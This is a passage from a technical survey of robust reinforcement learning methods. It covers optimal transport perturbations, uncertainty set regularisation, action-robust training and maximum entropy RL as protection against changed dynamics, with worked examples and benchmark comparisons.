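The minimum inside the expectation treats each nominal outcome $x$ separately and picks the $y$ with the lowest total of value and transport price. Queeney and colleagues conclude that a function $g$, which replaces each sampled next state with a nearby worse one, is enough to find the worst case:

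$$\min_{g}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\big[V(g(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\hat p}\big[d(x,g(x))\big]\le\epsilon$$

As stated, the theorem is too strong. At $\lambda=2$ the adversary does equally well by leaving the robot at A or moving it to B, and the worst case moves one ninth of A's probability. A function has to send all of A's probability to the same place. That would require a budget of 0.9, so with a budget of 0.1 it can't move anything and the value stays at 9.8. The result holds if the adversary may randomise, or if no single next state has positive probability.

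The gap matters for failures far from the nominal next state. When the nominal dynamics are deterministic, as in all five of the paper's tasks, a function can only replace the next state with another state inside the radius. The full transport set also allows a small probability of a much longer jump. After the second action, for example, the full set can move about 0.011 of probability from B to C and lower the value to 7.91, while no allowed function can lower it below 8.

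### The training step

Queeney and colleagues apply the method to safe reinforcement learning, where each step produces a safety cost as well as a reward. The agent must maximise reward while keeping its expected total safety cost below a limit. The robust version uses the lowest reward and the highest safety cost over the uncertainty set, and these two worst cases may come from different kernels.

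Two small neural networks supply the perturbations, one for reward and one for safety cost. If the agent moved from $s$ to $\hat s'$, a network with output $\delta$ replaces $\hat s'$ with

$$g(s,a,\hat s') = s + (\hat s'-s)(1+\delta)$$

Each component of $\delta$ is therefore a percentage change to the movement of one state variable. The transport cost is the average of the squared components. One round of training goes as follows.

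1. The agent acts in the nominal environment and stores its transitions.
2. The training program draws a batch of stored transitions. It adjusts the reward network to lower the estimated value of the altered next states, and the safety network to raise their estimated safety cost. A penalty keeps the average perturbation near the budget.
3. The program updates the reward estimate towards $r+\gamma V_r(g_r)$ and the safety estimate towards $c+\gamma V_c(g_c)$, where $c$ is the observed safety cost and $g_r$ and $g_c$ are the altered next states.
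4. An ordinary safe-learning algorithm improves the policy using these estimates.

The altered next states are used only in the calculation in the third step. The robot never visits them, so no adversary has to push it during data collection, and the simulator doesn't need adjustable friction or mass. In principle, the data could come from a physical robot. The method also needs only one observed next state per transition, whereas the sampling methods for KL sets need several from the same starting point.

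In the experiments, the average perturbation is 2%, and the program clips every component at 4%. If a joint turns by 10 degrees in the nominal environment, it turns by between 9.6 and 10.4 degrees in the altered one. The adversary can't move a state variable that doesn't change in the nominal step, so it can't set a resting joint in motion with a sudden push. But it may act at every step, so small changes can add up to a lasting difference, such as a limb that always swings slightly too far.

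### Results for return and safety

The five tasks come from the Real-World RL Suite, a set of simulated control problems. In one, a cart has to swing up a pole. In the other four, a two-legged walker or a four-legged robot has to walk or run. Depending on the task, a step counts as unsafe when the cart leaves a permitted range, a joint moves too fast or a joint angle is too large. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps, of which at most 100 may be unsafe on average. Queeney and colleagues trained five policies per task and then changed the length of the pole, the length of the walker's torso or the density of the four-legged robot's torso.

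The table gives averages over all tasks and test environments, with reward and safety cost relative to ordinary safe reinforcement learning.

| Method | Test cases within the safety limit | Reward | Safety cost | What training needs beyond nominal data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | Nothing |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | Nothing |
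| Adversarial actions, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | An adversary that acts in the environment |
| Adversarial actions, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | An adversary that acts in the environment |
| Domain randomisation, tested parameter | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | An adjustable simulator |
| Domain randomisation, another parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | An adjustable simulator |

The comparison with domain randomisation is the most direct support for a general set. The transport method used no information about which parameter would change. Domain randomisation earned the most reward when it varied the parameter that changed in the test, but it broke the safety limit more often than the transport method, possibly because it optimises average performance. When it varied a different parameter, such as friction when the test changed torso density, it was hardly safer than ordinary learning.

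Adversarial actions gave similar safety at test time but caused harm during training. That method had the highest training cost on the four-legged tasks, while transport perturbations had the lowest total training cost across the tasks. The improvement also held with a second safe-learning algorithm, where the share of safe test cases rose from 62% to 92%.

Reward in the unchanged environment fell in most cases. The worst-case guarantee may not explain the gains, because a large change in torso length could alter individual movements by more than 4%. The tests were run in simulation, changed only one physical parameter for each kind of robot, and included nothing like a collapsed floor.

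### A softer worst case

Queeney and Mouhacine Benosman also developed a variant called Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty, or RAMU (2023). It replaces the transport method's hard-bounded set with a probability distribution over transition kernels, then uses a risk measure to give extra weight to the kernels that lead to low value.

Suppose the probability moved from A to B is equally likely to be 0, 0.1 or 0.2. "Forward" is then worth 9.8, 9.6 or 9.4. The average is 9.6 and the worst case is 9.4. A risk measure that averages the worst two thirds of outcomes gives 9.5. The designer no longer has to define an uncertainty set, but must supply the distribution over kernels and the degree of risk aversion.

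For some distributions, RAMU needs no adjustable simulator. Queeney and colleagues describe RAMU as protecting against the worst *distribution* over kernels near the chosen distribution, which is a weaker guarantee than protection against the worst kernel. This description fits their results, in which RAMU earned slightly more reward than the transport method but was safe in fewer test cases (80% against 87%). *Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing method, likewise reports that RAMU lowers risk but also lowers return.

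### Perturbing a transition function's parameters

Transport perturbations change the outcome of a step, whereas *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Control Tasks with Uncertainty Set Regularization* (Zhang, Wang and Boedecker, 2022) changes the parameters of the function that produces the outcome. The paper writes the kernel as $P(s'|s,a;w)$, where $w$ could be physical quantities or the weights of a learned model. Its uncertainty set contains the kernels whose parameters are close to nominal values $\bar w$.

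For small changes, the expected value of the next state is roughly linear in $w$. If $w$ may move a distance $\alpha$ in any direction, the worst case is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{\bar w}[V(s')] - \alpha\,\big\|\nabla_w\,\mathbb{E}_{\bar w}[V(s')]\big\|_2$$

The penalty, called the Uncertainty Set Regularizer (USR), is large where a small change in the parameters would greatly change the expected value. The agent doesn't have to search the set, because the gradient gives the worst direction.

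The published formula differs from this expression in one respect. It takes the norm separately for each possible next state and then adds up the results:

$$\alpha\int\big\|\nabla_w P(s'|s,a;\bar w)\,V(s')\big\|_2\,ds'$$

The published penalty is at least as large as the penalty above, because it lets the adversary choose different parameters for each next state. It can be much larger. If every next state has the same value, changing the kernel can't affect the expected value, so the penalty above is zero, but the published penalty is still positive unless that value is zero.

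A ball treats all parameters alike, so Zhang and colleagues also propose an adversarial set whose shape depends on the value gradient. The program samples a next state and differentiates its value with respect to $w$. It then normalises the gradient to length 1 and uses the size of each component as the permitted range for the corresponding parameter, so parameters that affect the value more get a wider range.

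Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a particle at $(4,3)$ that moves towards a target at the origin, with a separate friction-like parameter for each direction. The particle has further to go horizontally, so the value function is more sensitive to horizontal friction. They give the normalised derivatives as 0.8 and 0.6, so the uncertainty set becomes an ellipse that is wider in the horizontal direction.

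This approach requires a parametrised transition function, which a model-based learner already has. For model-free algorithms, Zhang and colleagues place a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread around each observed next state and treat its mean as the parameter. The adversary then shifts the next state itself, much as in the transport method, and the uncertainty set is no longer defined in terms of friction or any other physical quantity.

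With this Gaussian model, the extra size of the published penalty has a familiar effect. Suppose that values are positive and change little across the width of the Gaussian. The penalty is then about $\alpha k V(s')$, where $k$ depends on the Gaussian's spread, and the learning target becomes

$$r+(\gamma-\alpha k)V(s')$$

This is ordinary learning with a smaller discount factor, as with the contamination set. The convergence theorem for the ball requires $\gamma+\alpha k\le1$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discount factor could therefore fall as low as 0.98, which would cut the effective horizon from 100 steps to 50. In the adversarial version, the direction of the value gradient can change $k$ by a factor of at most about 1.25. Much of the penalty may therefore have little to do with sensitivity, and comparison with a baseline that uses a lower discount factor would show how much.

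*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly et al., 2026) uses an even simpler penalty. When the value function is a weighted sum of features, the penalty is a multiple of the norm of the weights, excluding the first weight. Larger weights let the value vary more steeply, but the penalty is the same for every state and action. Like Roy and colleagues' relaxed penalty, it doesn't change the ranking of actions when applied to reward in a task that never ends. The experiments also vary gravity during training, so they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

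### Benchmark and robot results for USR

Zhang and colleagues tested USR on six tasks from the same suite, using the pole and cart, the walker and the four-legged robot. They trained in the nominal environment and then varied four physical parameters per task, one at a time. At each value of a parameter, they recorded the return that 90% of test episodes exceeded, then averaged these returns over the parameter's range. They compared the adversarial set with two fixed sets, two ordinary penalties on network weights, and an algorithm with no penalty.

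The adversarial set often helps with disturbances that were not specified in advance, but not with all of them. It had the best average rank in four of the six tasks. One of its largest gains was in four-legged walking under changed friction, where it scored 970 out of a possible 1,000, against 684 without a penalty. But one of the ordinary weight penalties ranked higher in the walker's walking task, and another did at least as well in four-legged running. When the walker had to stand with altered joint damping, the adversarial set scored 515, lower than the 607 the algorithm scored without a penalty.

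Zhang and colleagues also transferred policies from simulation to the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 motors. They trained a standard algorithm with and without the adversarial set and ran each policy 50 times on the physical robot. In the standing task, the robust policy performed about as well as in simulation, while the ordinary one failed to stand. In the walking task, the ordinary policy hardly moved its legs. The robust policy moved all four and went faster, but did much worse than in simulation.

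Domain randomisation still did better at walking, although the adversarial set could replace it for standing. The randomised simulator varied the robot's mass, centre of mass, motor strength, motor friction, sensor delay and starting position. The sensor delay was up to 40 milliseconds, longer than one control step of about 30. A small shift in the next state doesn't imitate such a delay well, so knowledge of the robot's sensors may explain part of domain randomisation's advantage at walking. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the six factors.

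Domain randomisation used that knowledge but learned more slowly, and Zhang and colleagues found its ranges hard to set. When they varied the motor controller's gain widely, the agent failed to learn even in simulation, but when they varied it narrowly, the policy didn't transfer to the robot. They suggest combining the methods so that the adversarial set reduces the range the simulator has to cover.

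### When the value function is wrong

One objection is that these methods are circular, because they use the value function to choose disturbances and then train the value function on those disturbances. Suppose the robot has never visited C and estimates its value as 9 instead of 0. An adversary that relies on this estimate would not move the robot from B to C, whatever the budget, because the move appears to help the robot. Training therefore leaves out C, the most dangerous state.

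A partial answer is that ordinary reinforcement learning is circular in the same way, since it also updates value estimates from other estimates. Robust value iteration still converges if it minimises exactly and updates every state regularly, so a bad initial estimate leads to the wrong disturbances only temporarily. Contamination and total variation sets also need value estimates and would overlook C for the same reason.

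This answer assumes that the agent can learn what happens at C. If the nominal environment never leads there, the stored transitions contain no evidence to correct the estimate. A neural network can also predict values well at the states it has seen and still have the wrong slope between them, and both methods depend on that slope. Queeney and colleagues remark that perturbations which exceed the budget only add robustness, but a larger perturbation doesn't help if it goes in the wrong direction.

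Small perturbations reduce the problem because a limit of, say, 4% keeps altered next states close to states the agent has visited, where its value estimates are likely to be better. But the same limit excludes distant failures, and raising it to cover them makes the method rely on value estimates for states where the agent has no data.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of the adversarial set with the corresponding ball, which ignores the value gradient, comes closest to testing whether the directions matter. The adversarial set had the better average rank in all six tasks. But the two sets also differed in strength. At the same $\alpha$, the ball's penalty under the published formula is about $\sqrt n$ times as large, where $n$ is the number of state variables, or roughly five times as large for the walker. In three of the tasks, $\alpha$ also differed by a factor of five or ten. The better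 ranks could therefore reflect a better-sized penalty as much as better directions.

Transport perturbations lack even this comparison. The share of safe test cases rose from 51% to 87%, which suggests that the value estimates were good enough to help in those tasks. A control with random perturbations of the same size would show how much of the gain came from the direction of the transport perturbations.

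## The case for perturbing the agent's actions

Shifting next states directly can put a robot in a position it could never reach. Another option is to perturb the action and let the training environment determine the next state. Every disturbed step is then one the environment can produce, and the agent can observe what follows.

### Disturbances as wrong actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, observe that many physical disturbances act like a wrong action. If someone pushes a robot, it moves as if it had briefly taken a different action. If the robot is heavier than it was in training, it moves as if a constant force were working against its motors. A designer could therefore limit how far the executed action may depart from the intended one, instead of listing possible pushes and masses. They set this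 limit with a single number, $\alpha$. They see it as an answer to two problems: the theory of robust MDPs left unclear where the uncertainty set should come from, and the deep-learning methods of the time needed control over a simulator.

In some tasks, the agent's chosen action may not be carried out as intended. The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists noisy actuators, limited power and actuator failure as causes. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatment, where a policy recommends a drug and the patient may refuse it, forget it or take too much.

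The match is only partial for other disturbances. If a cart with one motor and no friction is 10% heavier than in training, it accelerates as if the motor had delivered about 91% of the intended force, so the change of mass is exactly equivalent to a change of action. If the cart is 10% lighter and the motor is at full power, it accelerates as if the motor had delivered about 111% of its maximum force, which no available action can produce. The match is even worse for pushes on a walking robot. While the robot's feet are off the ground, a push can change the path of its centre of mass, which its motors can't do by bending its joints.

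### The probabilistic and noisy versions

Suppose that the agent's policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ and an adversary's policy $\bar\pi$ picks action $\bar a$. In the probabilistic version, the environment executes $\bar a$ with probability $\alpha$ and $a$ otherwise. In the noisy version, it always executes the weighted mix

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,\bar a$$

In both versions the agent maximises its return against the worst $\bar\pi$, and $\alpha=0$ gives the ordinary problem.

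Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The agent chooses 0.5 and the adversary chooses −1. In the probabilistic version, the motor receives 0.5 nine times out of ten and −1 the rest of the time. In the noisy version, it receives 0.35 every time. Tessler and colleagues associate the first with sudden pushes and the second with lasting changes such as extra mass. The noisy version needs actions that can be averaged, so it doesn't apply when the agent chooses between two separate actions.

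### The kernels that α allows

The probabilistic version is a robust problem over kernels, although the designer never writes down a set. Let $P^{\bar\pi}$ be the kernel that results when the adversary acts alone. Tessler and colleagues show that the agent is optimising against the worst member of

$$\mathcal P_\alpha=\{(1-\alpha)P+\alpha P^{\bar\pi}\;:\;\bar\pi \text{ any policy}\}$$

The rewards change in the same way, to $(1-\alpha)r+\alpha r^{\bar\pi}$. The kernel and the reward must use the same $\bar\pi$, but the published formula minimises over them separately, which would let the adversary combine the reward of one wrong action with the transition probabilities of another.

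This looks like Wang and Zou's contamination set, except that the mixed-in distribution must be one that the available actions can produce. At $R=\alpha$, the action-robust set of kernels therefore lies inside the contamination set. Like a transport set, the action-robust set contains kernels besides the nominal one even when the nominal environment is deterministic, provided that different actions have different results.

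In the robot example, "forward" is worth 9.8 and the second action is worth 8. If the agent chooses "forward", the only harm the adversary can do is to substitute the second action. With $\alpha=0.1$ the value is

$$0.9\times 9.8+0.1\times 8=9.62$$

The robot lands on A with probability 0.81 and on B with probability 0.19. A contamination set of the same size gives a value of 8.82, because it includes transitions in which the robot falls through the collapsed floor at C. No action leads to C in the nominal environment, so the action-robust set excludes transitions to C for every $\alpha$, and even at $\alpha=1$ the value is 8.

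The list of actions therefore partly defines the uncertainty set. If the robot had a third action that led straight to C, the adversary would choose it and the value of "forward" would drop to 8.82. The same $\alpha$ can mean mild or severe disturbances, depending on how harmful the robot's available actions can be.

Tessler and colleagues call it a major advantage that the designer supplies only $\alpha$, or a version of it that varies by state, but they acknowledge that the method can't handle every kind of worst-case perturbation. For example, it can't handle a collapsed floor.

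### How the robust policy differs from the ordinary one

For the probabilistic version, the Bellman equation splits into a part that belongs to the agent and a part that belongs to the adversary:

$$V(s)=(1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a)+\alpha\min_b Q(s,b)$$

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The second term of $V(s)$ does not depend on the agent's action in state $s$, so picking the action with the highest $Q$ is optimal. Some optimal policy is therefore deterministic.

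It also follows that $\alpha$ affects the policy only through the values of later states, which is why the robot in the example still goes forward. But the adversary's term differs from state to state, so the agent learns to avoid states where one wrong action would be disastrous. In a task that never ends, a contamination set has no such effect, because the corresponding term is the same in every state.

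Cliff Walking, a standard grid task that Liu and colleagues use as a test, shows the difference. The agent has to get from one corner to another past a cliff, with a penalty of 1 for each move and 100 for a fall. The shortest route runs along the edge, where at $\alpha=0.1$ the adversary adds an expected penalty of about 10 to every step. A route one row further from the cliff is only two moves longer, and a fall from it takes two wrong actions in a row, so the chance of falling is about 1 in 100 per step.

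In the noisy version, the effects of the agent's and the adversary's choices can't be separated, and the best policy may have to randomise. Tessler and colleagues prove this with a task that has one state, actions from −1 to 1 and a reward equal to the square of the executed action. Take $\alpha=0.1$. If the agent always plays 1, the adversary plays −1, the executed action is 0.8 and the reward is 0.64. If the agent instead plays 1 or −1 with equal probability, the adversary can't predict the sign of the agent's action, so its best choice is 0 and the expected reward is 0.81.

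### Policy iteration

To solve the probabilistic version, Tessler and colleagues alternate between the two players. In each round:

1. The algorithm holds the adversary's policy fixed and finds the agent's best reply. This is an ordinary MDP in which a known policy takes over with probability $\alpha$, so any standard solver will do.
2. In each state, the adversary switches to the action with the lowest immediate reward plus discounted value, with values taken from the current pair of policies.

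Suppose the robot's adversary starts by choosing "forward" too. The agent's best reply is "forward", worth 9.8. The adversary compares 9.8 with 8 and switches to the second action. "Forward" is still the best reply, so the process stops at 9.62.

A softer variant moves the adversary's policy only a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the new choice. With $\eta=0.5$, the robot's adversary would choose the second action half the time after one round and three quarters of the time after two, and the value would fall from 9.8 to 9.71 and then 9.665. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$, which at $\gamma=0.99$ is 0.99 for a full switch and 0.999 for $\eta=0.1$. Tessler and colleagues expect the softer variant to be less sensitive to errors, but leave the analysis of those errors to later work. They also show that the adversary's new choice is the one that a gradient step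 would favour, which justifies using gradients when the policies are neural networks.

The convergence proof doesn't carry over to the noisy version, where the second step requires solving a small game between the two players in every state instead of a single minimisation. Tessler and colleagues still use the same scheme for this version and describe it as a heuristic.

### The deep version and its results

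The deep version, AR-DDPG, extends DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions. DDPG trains an actor $\mu$ and a critic $Q$, both neural networks. AR-DDPG adds a second actor $\bar\mu$ for the adversary. During training, the environment executes the adversary's action with probability $\alpha$, or the mix of the two actions in the noisy version, plus some noise for exploration. The critic learns the value of the two policies together. In the probabilistic version its target is

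$$r+\gamma\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s'))+\alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big]$$

The program updates the agent's actor $N$ times to raise $Q$, then updates the adversary once to lower it. Neither update requires a simulator with adjustable mass or friction.

Tessler and colleagues first compared settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They tried five values of $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, four values of $N$ from 2 to 20 and three kinds of exploration noise. They trained each configuration with five random seeds and ran each final policy for 100 episodes, without an adversary but with body masses the agent had not seen in training. The probabilistic version did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15 and did worse outside that range. The noisy version was often competitive, but small changes in the settings could change its results drastically.

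They then used $\alpha=0.1$, the value chosen on Hopper, on other simulated tasks, where they replaced the agent's action with a random one at various rates or changed the robot's mass. In most tasks both versions beat ordinary DDPG, and neither was consistently better than the other.

The guarantee covers tests that randomly replace up to 10% of actions, since a random action is never worse than the adversary's. For the probabilistic version, it doesn't extend to tests that change the robot's mass, because in a deterministic simulator every kernel in the uncertainty set gives the nominal next state a probability of at least 0.9, and a robot with a different mass will almost never land in exactly that state. The improvement with unseen masses is therefore evidence that training against wrong actions also helps against disturbances outside the uncertainty set, as a designer who doesn't know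 the likely disturbances would hope.

Both versions also earned more reward than DDPG in most tasks without disturbances. A robust policy can't beat the true optimum in the nominal environment, so ordinary DDPG must have failed to reach it. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the adversary acts as a regulariser. Exploration is another possible cause, because on Hopper the probabilistic version beat the baseline even without exploration noise.

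A further experiment partly separates the two explanations. Tessler and colleagues removed the adversary from data collection and kept it only in the learning updates. The noisy version kept most of its advantage, but the probabilistic version needed the adversary to act in the environment as well. This requirement is a drawback for training on physical robots, because adversarial actions caused harm during training in Queeney and colleagues' experiments.

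The clearest failure was on InvertedPendulum, where the agent balances a pole on a cart and the probabilistic version did worse than ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues suggest that settings chosen on Hopper may not suit every task, or that an adversary with this much control may stop the agent from ever learning to balance. A related result favours the second explanation. In theory it shouldn't matter which player gets the extra updates in the probabilistic version, but in practice performance fell when the adversary got them. But the agent also received fewer updates in that experiment, so the cause remains uncertain.

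### Efficient learning with guarantees

Policy iteration assumes the agent can compute exact best replies, which requires a known environment. Liu and colleagues remove this assumption for the probabilistic version in tasks with finitely many states and actions and episodes of $H$ steps. They write $\rho$ for $\alpha$.

Their main algorithm, ARRLC, estimates the transition kernel and rewards from experience and keeps two estimates of every value, one deliberately too high and one deliberately too low. The agent chooses the action with the best high estimate, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about. The adversary chooses the action with the worst low estimate, and its choice replaces the agent's with probability $\rho$. As data accumulate, the two estimates converge. With high probability the low one is a lower bound on the policy's worst-case return, so the user gets it as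 a certificate with each policy.

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, ARRLC finds a policy within a small $\epsilon$ of the best worst-case return after about

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\epsilon^2}$$

episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Its regret, the total shortfall in worst-case return over $K$ episodes of learning, grows as $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. Both rates match the known lower limits for ordinary reinforcement learning, so protection against wrong actions costs essentially no extra data. A general algorithm for two-player games would need about $A$ times as many episodes. Liu and colleagues also give a model-free algorithm, but its bound grows with $H^5$. For episodes of 100 steps that is 10,000 times as many episodes, although the true difference may be smaller than the bounds suggest.

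Liu and colleagues trained agents on Cliff Walking and a pole-balancing task with $\rho=0.2$, then replaced some of the agents' actions, either with random ones or with a fixed bad one, such as a step towards the cliff. ARRLC earned much more reward overall than a similar non-robust algorithm, and it converged faster than an earlier robust method by Klima and colleagues. It succeeded at pole balancing with an adversary twice as strong as Tessler and colleagues', which suggests that strength alone may not explain the InvertedPendulum failure, though the algorithms and tests were different. The tests disturbed only the agents' actions, so the results don't show whether the policies would cope with a longer pole or a heavier cart.

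### Training without a second network

An adversary network must also be trained, and its quality limits how robust the agent becomes. Some researchers therefore train a population of adversaries. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) instead removes the adversary network.

In their formulation the environment executes $a+\delta$, where no component of $\delta$ may exceed a limit $\varepsilon$. For commands between −1 and 1, the noisy version with $\alpha=0.1$ can shift an action by at most 0.2, which is also the $\varepsilon$ that Nie and colleagues use in most tasks. An extra critic learns the value of the current policy under the worst sequence of such shifts, with the target

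$$r+\gamma\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}Q_{\text{adv}}(s',\mu(s')+\delta)$$

The program finds the minimum by taking 15 to 20 gradient steps on $\delta$. Only exploration noise disturbs the agent's actions, so training doesn't expose it to an adversary's actions.

The policy then maximises a weighted average of this critic and an ordinary one, with 40% to 60% of the weight on the ordinary one. When an update that would help one critic's objective would hurt the other's, the program removes the conflicting part of each gradient, a technique known as gradient surgery. Nie and colleagues build the method into two standard algorithms, PPO and TD3 (a refinement of DDPG).

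The table gives average returns from Nie and colleagues' TD3 experiments on four simulated walking and running tasks. The first number in each cell is the return without disturbance, and the second is the return under the strongest attack, for which they trained a separate critic against each policy.

| Task | TD3 | TD3 with random action noise | Better of Tessler and colleagues' two versions | Nie and colleagues' method |
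|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,548 / 719 | 5,330 / 2,130 | 705 / 56 | 6,228 / 2,853 |
| Walker2d | 3,953 / 740 | 3,830 / 1,064 | 2,616 / 1,070 | 4,725 / 1,172 |
| Hopper | 3,155 / 621 | 2,887 / 778 | 2,865 / 806 | 3,618 / 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,745 / 2,941 | 11,167 / 2,902 | 1,461 / 676 | 12,088 / 3,228 |

The 2019 methods did much worse here than in the original experiments. Their returns were lower than the ordinary algorithm's in all four undisturbed tasks, and about 85% lower on Ant and HalfCheetah. Part of the gap may come from the baseline, since TD3 is a stronger algorithm than the DDPG that Tessler and colleagues compared against. Nie and colleagues also kept the originally recommended settings, which came from tests on Hopper, the task where the 2019 methods lost the least return. Even so, whether action robustness improves undisturbed performance depends on the algorithm and settings,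 so the improvement can't count as a general property of the uncertainty set.

Nie and colleagues' method had the best average in every column of their comparison, but the size of its advantage over random noise depended on the attack. Under a weaker attack, which used an ordinary critic to choose the shifts, it was clearly ahead in all four tasks, scoring 2,554 against 1,149 on Hopper, for example. Under the strongest attack, its lead in three of the four tasks was smaller than the standard error of either method. Without gradient surgery, its scores under that attack fell almost exactly to those of random noise. A designer who only wants some protection against wrong actions could add random noise to the actions in training and get a good part of the benefit.

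Searching for the worst $\delta$ slows each training step. On Walker2d, the same number of steps took 5.4 hours instead of 1.9, although the method matched TD3's undisturbed return in about half as many steps, which took 2.7 hours. The limit $\varepsilon$ also stays fixed throughout an episode, and Nie and colleagues note that real disturbances may vary in strength. Like Liu and colleagues, they tested only perturbed actions, so Tessler and colleagues' experiments that varied mass remain the main evidence here that this kind of training helps with changes to the robot itself.

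## The case for letting regularisation define the set

Perturbing actions requires little knowledge of the task, but the designer still has to choose what to perturb and train the agent against it. Some researchers argue that even this is unnecessary. Many learning algorithms already include a regularisation penalty, usually to encourage exploration or keep learning stable. Such a penalty often equals the harm that some adversary could do. When it does, the algorithm is already optimising against an uncertainty set, even if nobody has written the set down.

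### Entropy and changed rewards

The best-known example is maximum entropy reinforcement learning, which maximises

$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\tau\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the kernel and $T$ is the length of an episode. The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ is 0 if the policy always picks the same action and highest if it picks all actions equally often. The coefficient $\tau$ sets how much the agent gains from acting randomly.

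Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that at $\tau=1$ this objective is a worst-case return over a set of reward functions. With finitely many actions, the set contains every $\tilde r$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\log\sum_a e^{\,r(s_t,a)-\tilde r(s_t,a)}\Big]\le\epsilon$$

Because of the exponential, large cuts in reward use up a disproportionate share of the adversary's limit. The limit applies to an average over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can concentrate its changes on a few of them. The published theorem requires a positive $\epsilon$, but the equality is exact at $\epsilon=0$. A larger $\epsilon$ lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount.

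Suppose the robot from the earlier example makes a single choice, with a reward of 9.8 for "forward" and 8 for the second action. The maximum entropy policy picks "forward" 86% of the time. The worst-case reward is $r-\log\pi$, which is 9.95 for both actions. The adversary has made the robot indifferent between them, but by raising both rewards, and the original reward function isn't in the uncertainty set.

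*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) removes this oddity by using the KL divergence from a reference policy instead of the entropy. If the reference policy picks both actions equally often, the objective falls by a constant, $\log 2$, and the best policy stays the same. The set now includes the original reward. In the worst case both actions earn 9.26, so "forward" loses 0.54 and the second action gains 1.26. For every reward function in the set, the policy's expected return is at least the value of the regularised objective.

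This set is still narrow. The adversary can lower the reward of one action only by raising the other's, and it cannot cut either by more than $\log 2$, about 0.69. A fault that halves both rewards is outside the set. Other regularisers give other sets. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that any convex regulariser corresponds to an adversary that is penalised for changing the reward, and that the regulariser determines the penalty.

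### Entropy and changed transitions

A collapsed floor or a heavier robot changes the transitions, and here the result is weaker. Eysenbach and Levine measure the departure of a new kernel $\tilde p$ from the training kernel $p$ by

$$d(p,\tilde p)=\sum_t\log\sum_{a,s'}\frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a)}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a)}$$

with integrals in place of the inner sum for continuous problems. The set contains every kernel whose average $d$ is at most $\epsilon$.

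This measure is far more sensitive to lost outcomes than to new ones. If the floor collapses 10% of the time after either of the robot's actions, $d$ rises by only about 0.105. If a new wall blocks a movement that was possible in training, $d$ is infinite. In one of Eysenbach and Levine's worked examples, the next state has Gaussian noise, and the adversary shifts its mean by $\beta$ and doubles the variance of the noise. This gives a $d$ of $\beta^2/2$ plus a constant. Without the extra noise, the same shift has infinite $d$ if the state can take any value, so a steady push is outside the set.

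The theorem also requires a different reward. To protect a positive reward $r$, the designer has to train with

$$\bar r=\frac1T\log r(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(p(\cdot\mid s,a))$$

The second term is the randomness of the environment itself, which the designer has to know unless it is the same everywhere. The result is then a lower bound:

$$\min_{\tilde p}J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;T\,e^{J(\pi;p,\bar r)}$$

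Training on $\bar r$ raises the right-hand side, and with it the guaranteed minimum. Training on an ordinary reward also gives a guarantee, but for a different reward. When the environment's randomness is constant, this protected reward is proportional to $e^{T\bar r}$. Few designers would want to protect it, because in an episode of 1,000 steps, an extra 0.01 of training reward in one step multiplies the protected reward for that step by about 22,000.

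Eysenbach and Levine show that $\epsilon$ is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a larger $\tau$ gives a larger set. Their exact formula for $\epsilon$ also adds the entropy of the transitions. With finitely many outcomes, however, this sum is as large as the $d$ of the unchanged training kernel only if all possible pairs of action and outcome are equally likely. Otherwise the uncertainty set excludes the training kernel, just as the set for rewards excluded the original reward. Brekelmans and colleagues' correction applies only to rewards.

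### Tests of maximum entropy policies

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Eysenbach and Levine repeated Tessler and colleagues' tests with changed body masses. With a large entropy coefficient, maximum entropy learning did at least as well as both action-robust methods, without needing an adversary network.

Other tests compared the maximum entropy algorithm SAC with TD3, which learns a deterministic policy. One task was to push a puck to a goal, with an obstacle added only at test time. The TD3 policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the SAC policy used many routes and often got past it. Another test moved the puck partway through an episode, and only the policy with the largest entropy coefficient coped with large shifts.

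In the strictest test, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole placed in the worst position that a search could find. Both policies succeeded almost every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did.

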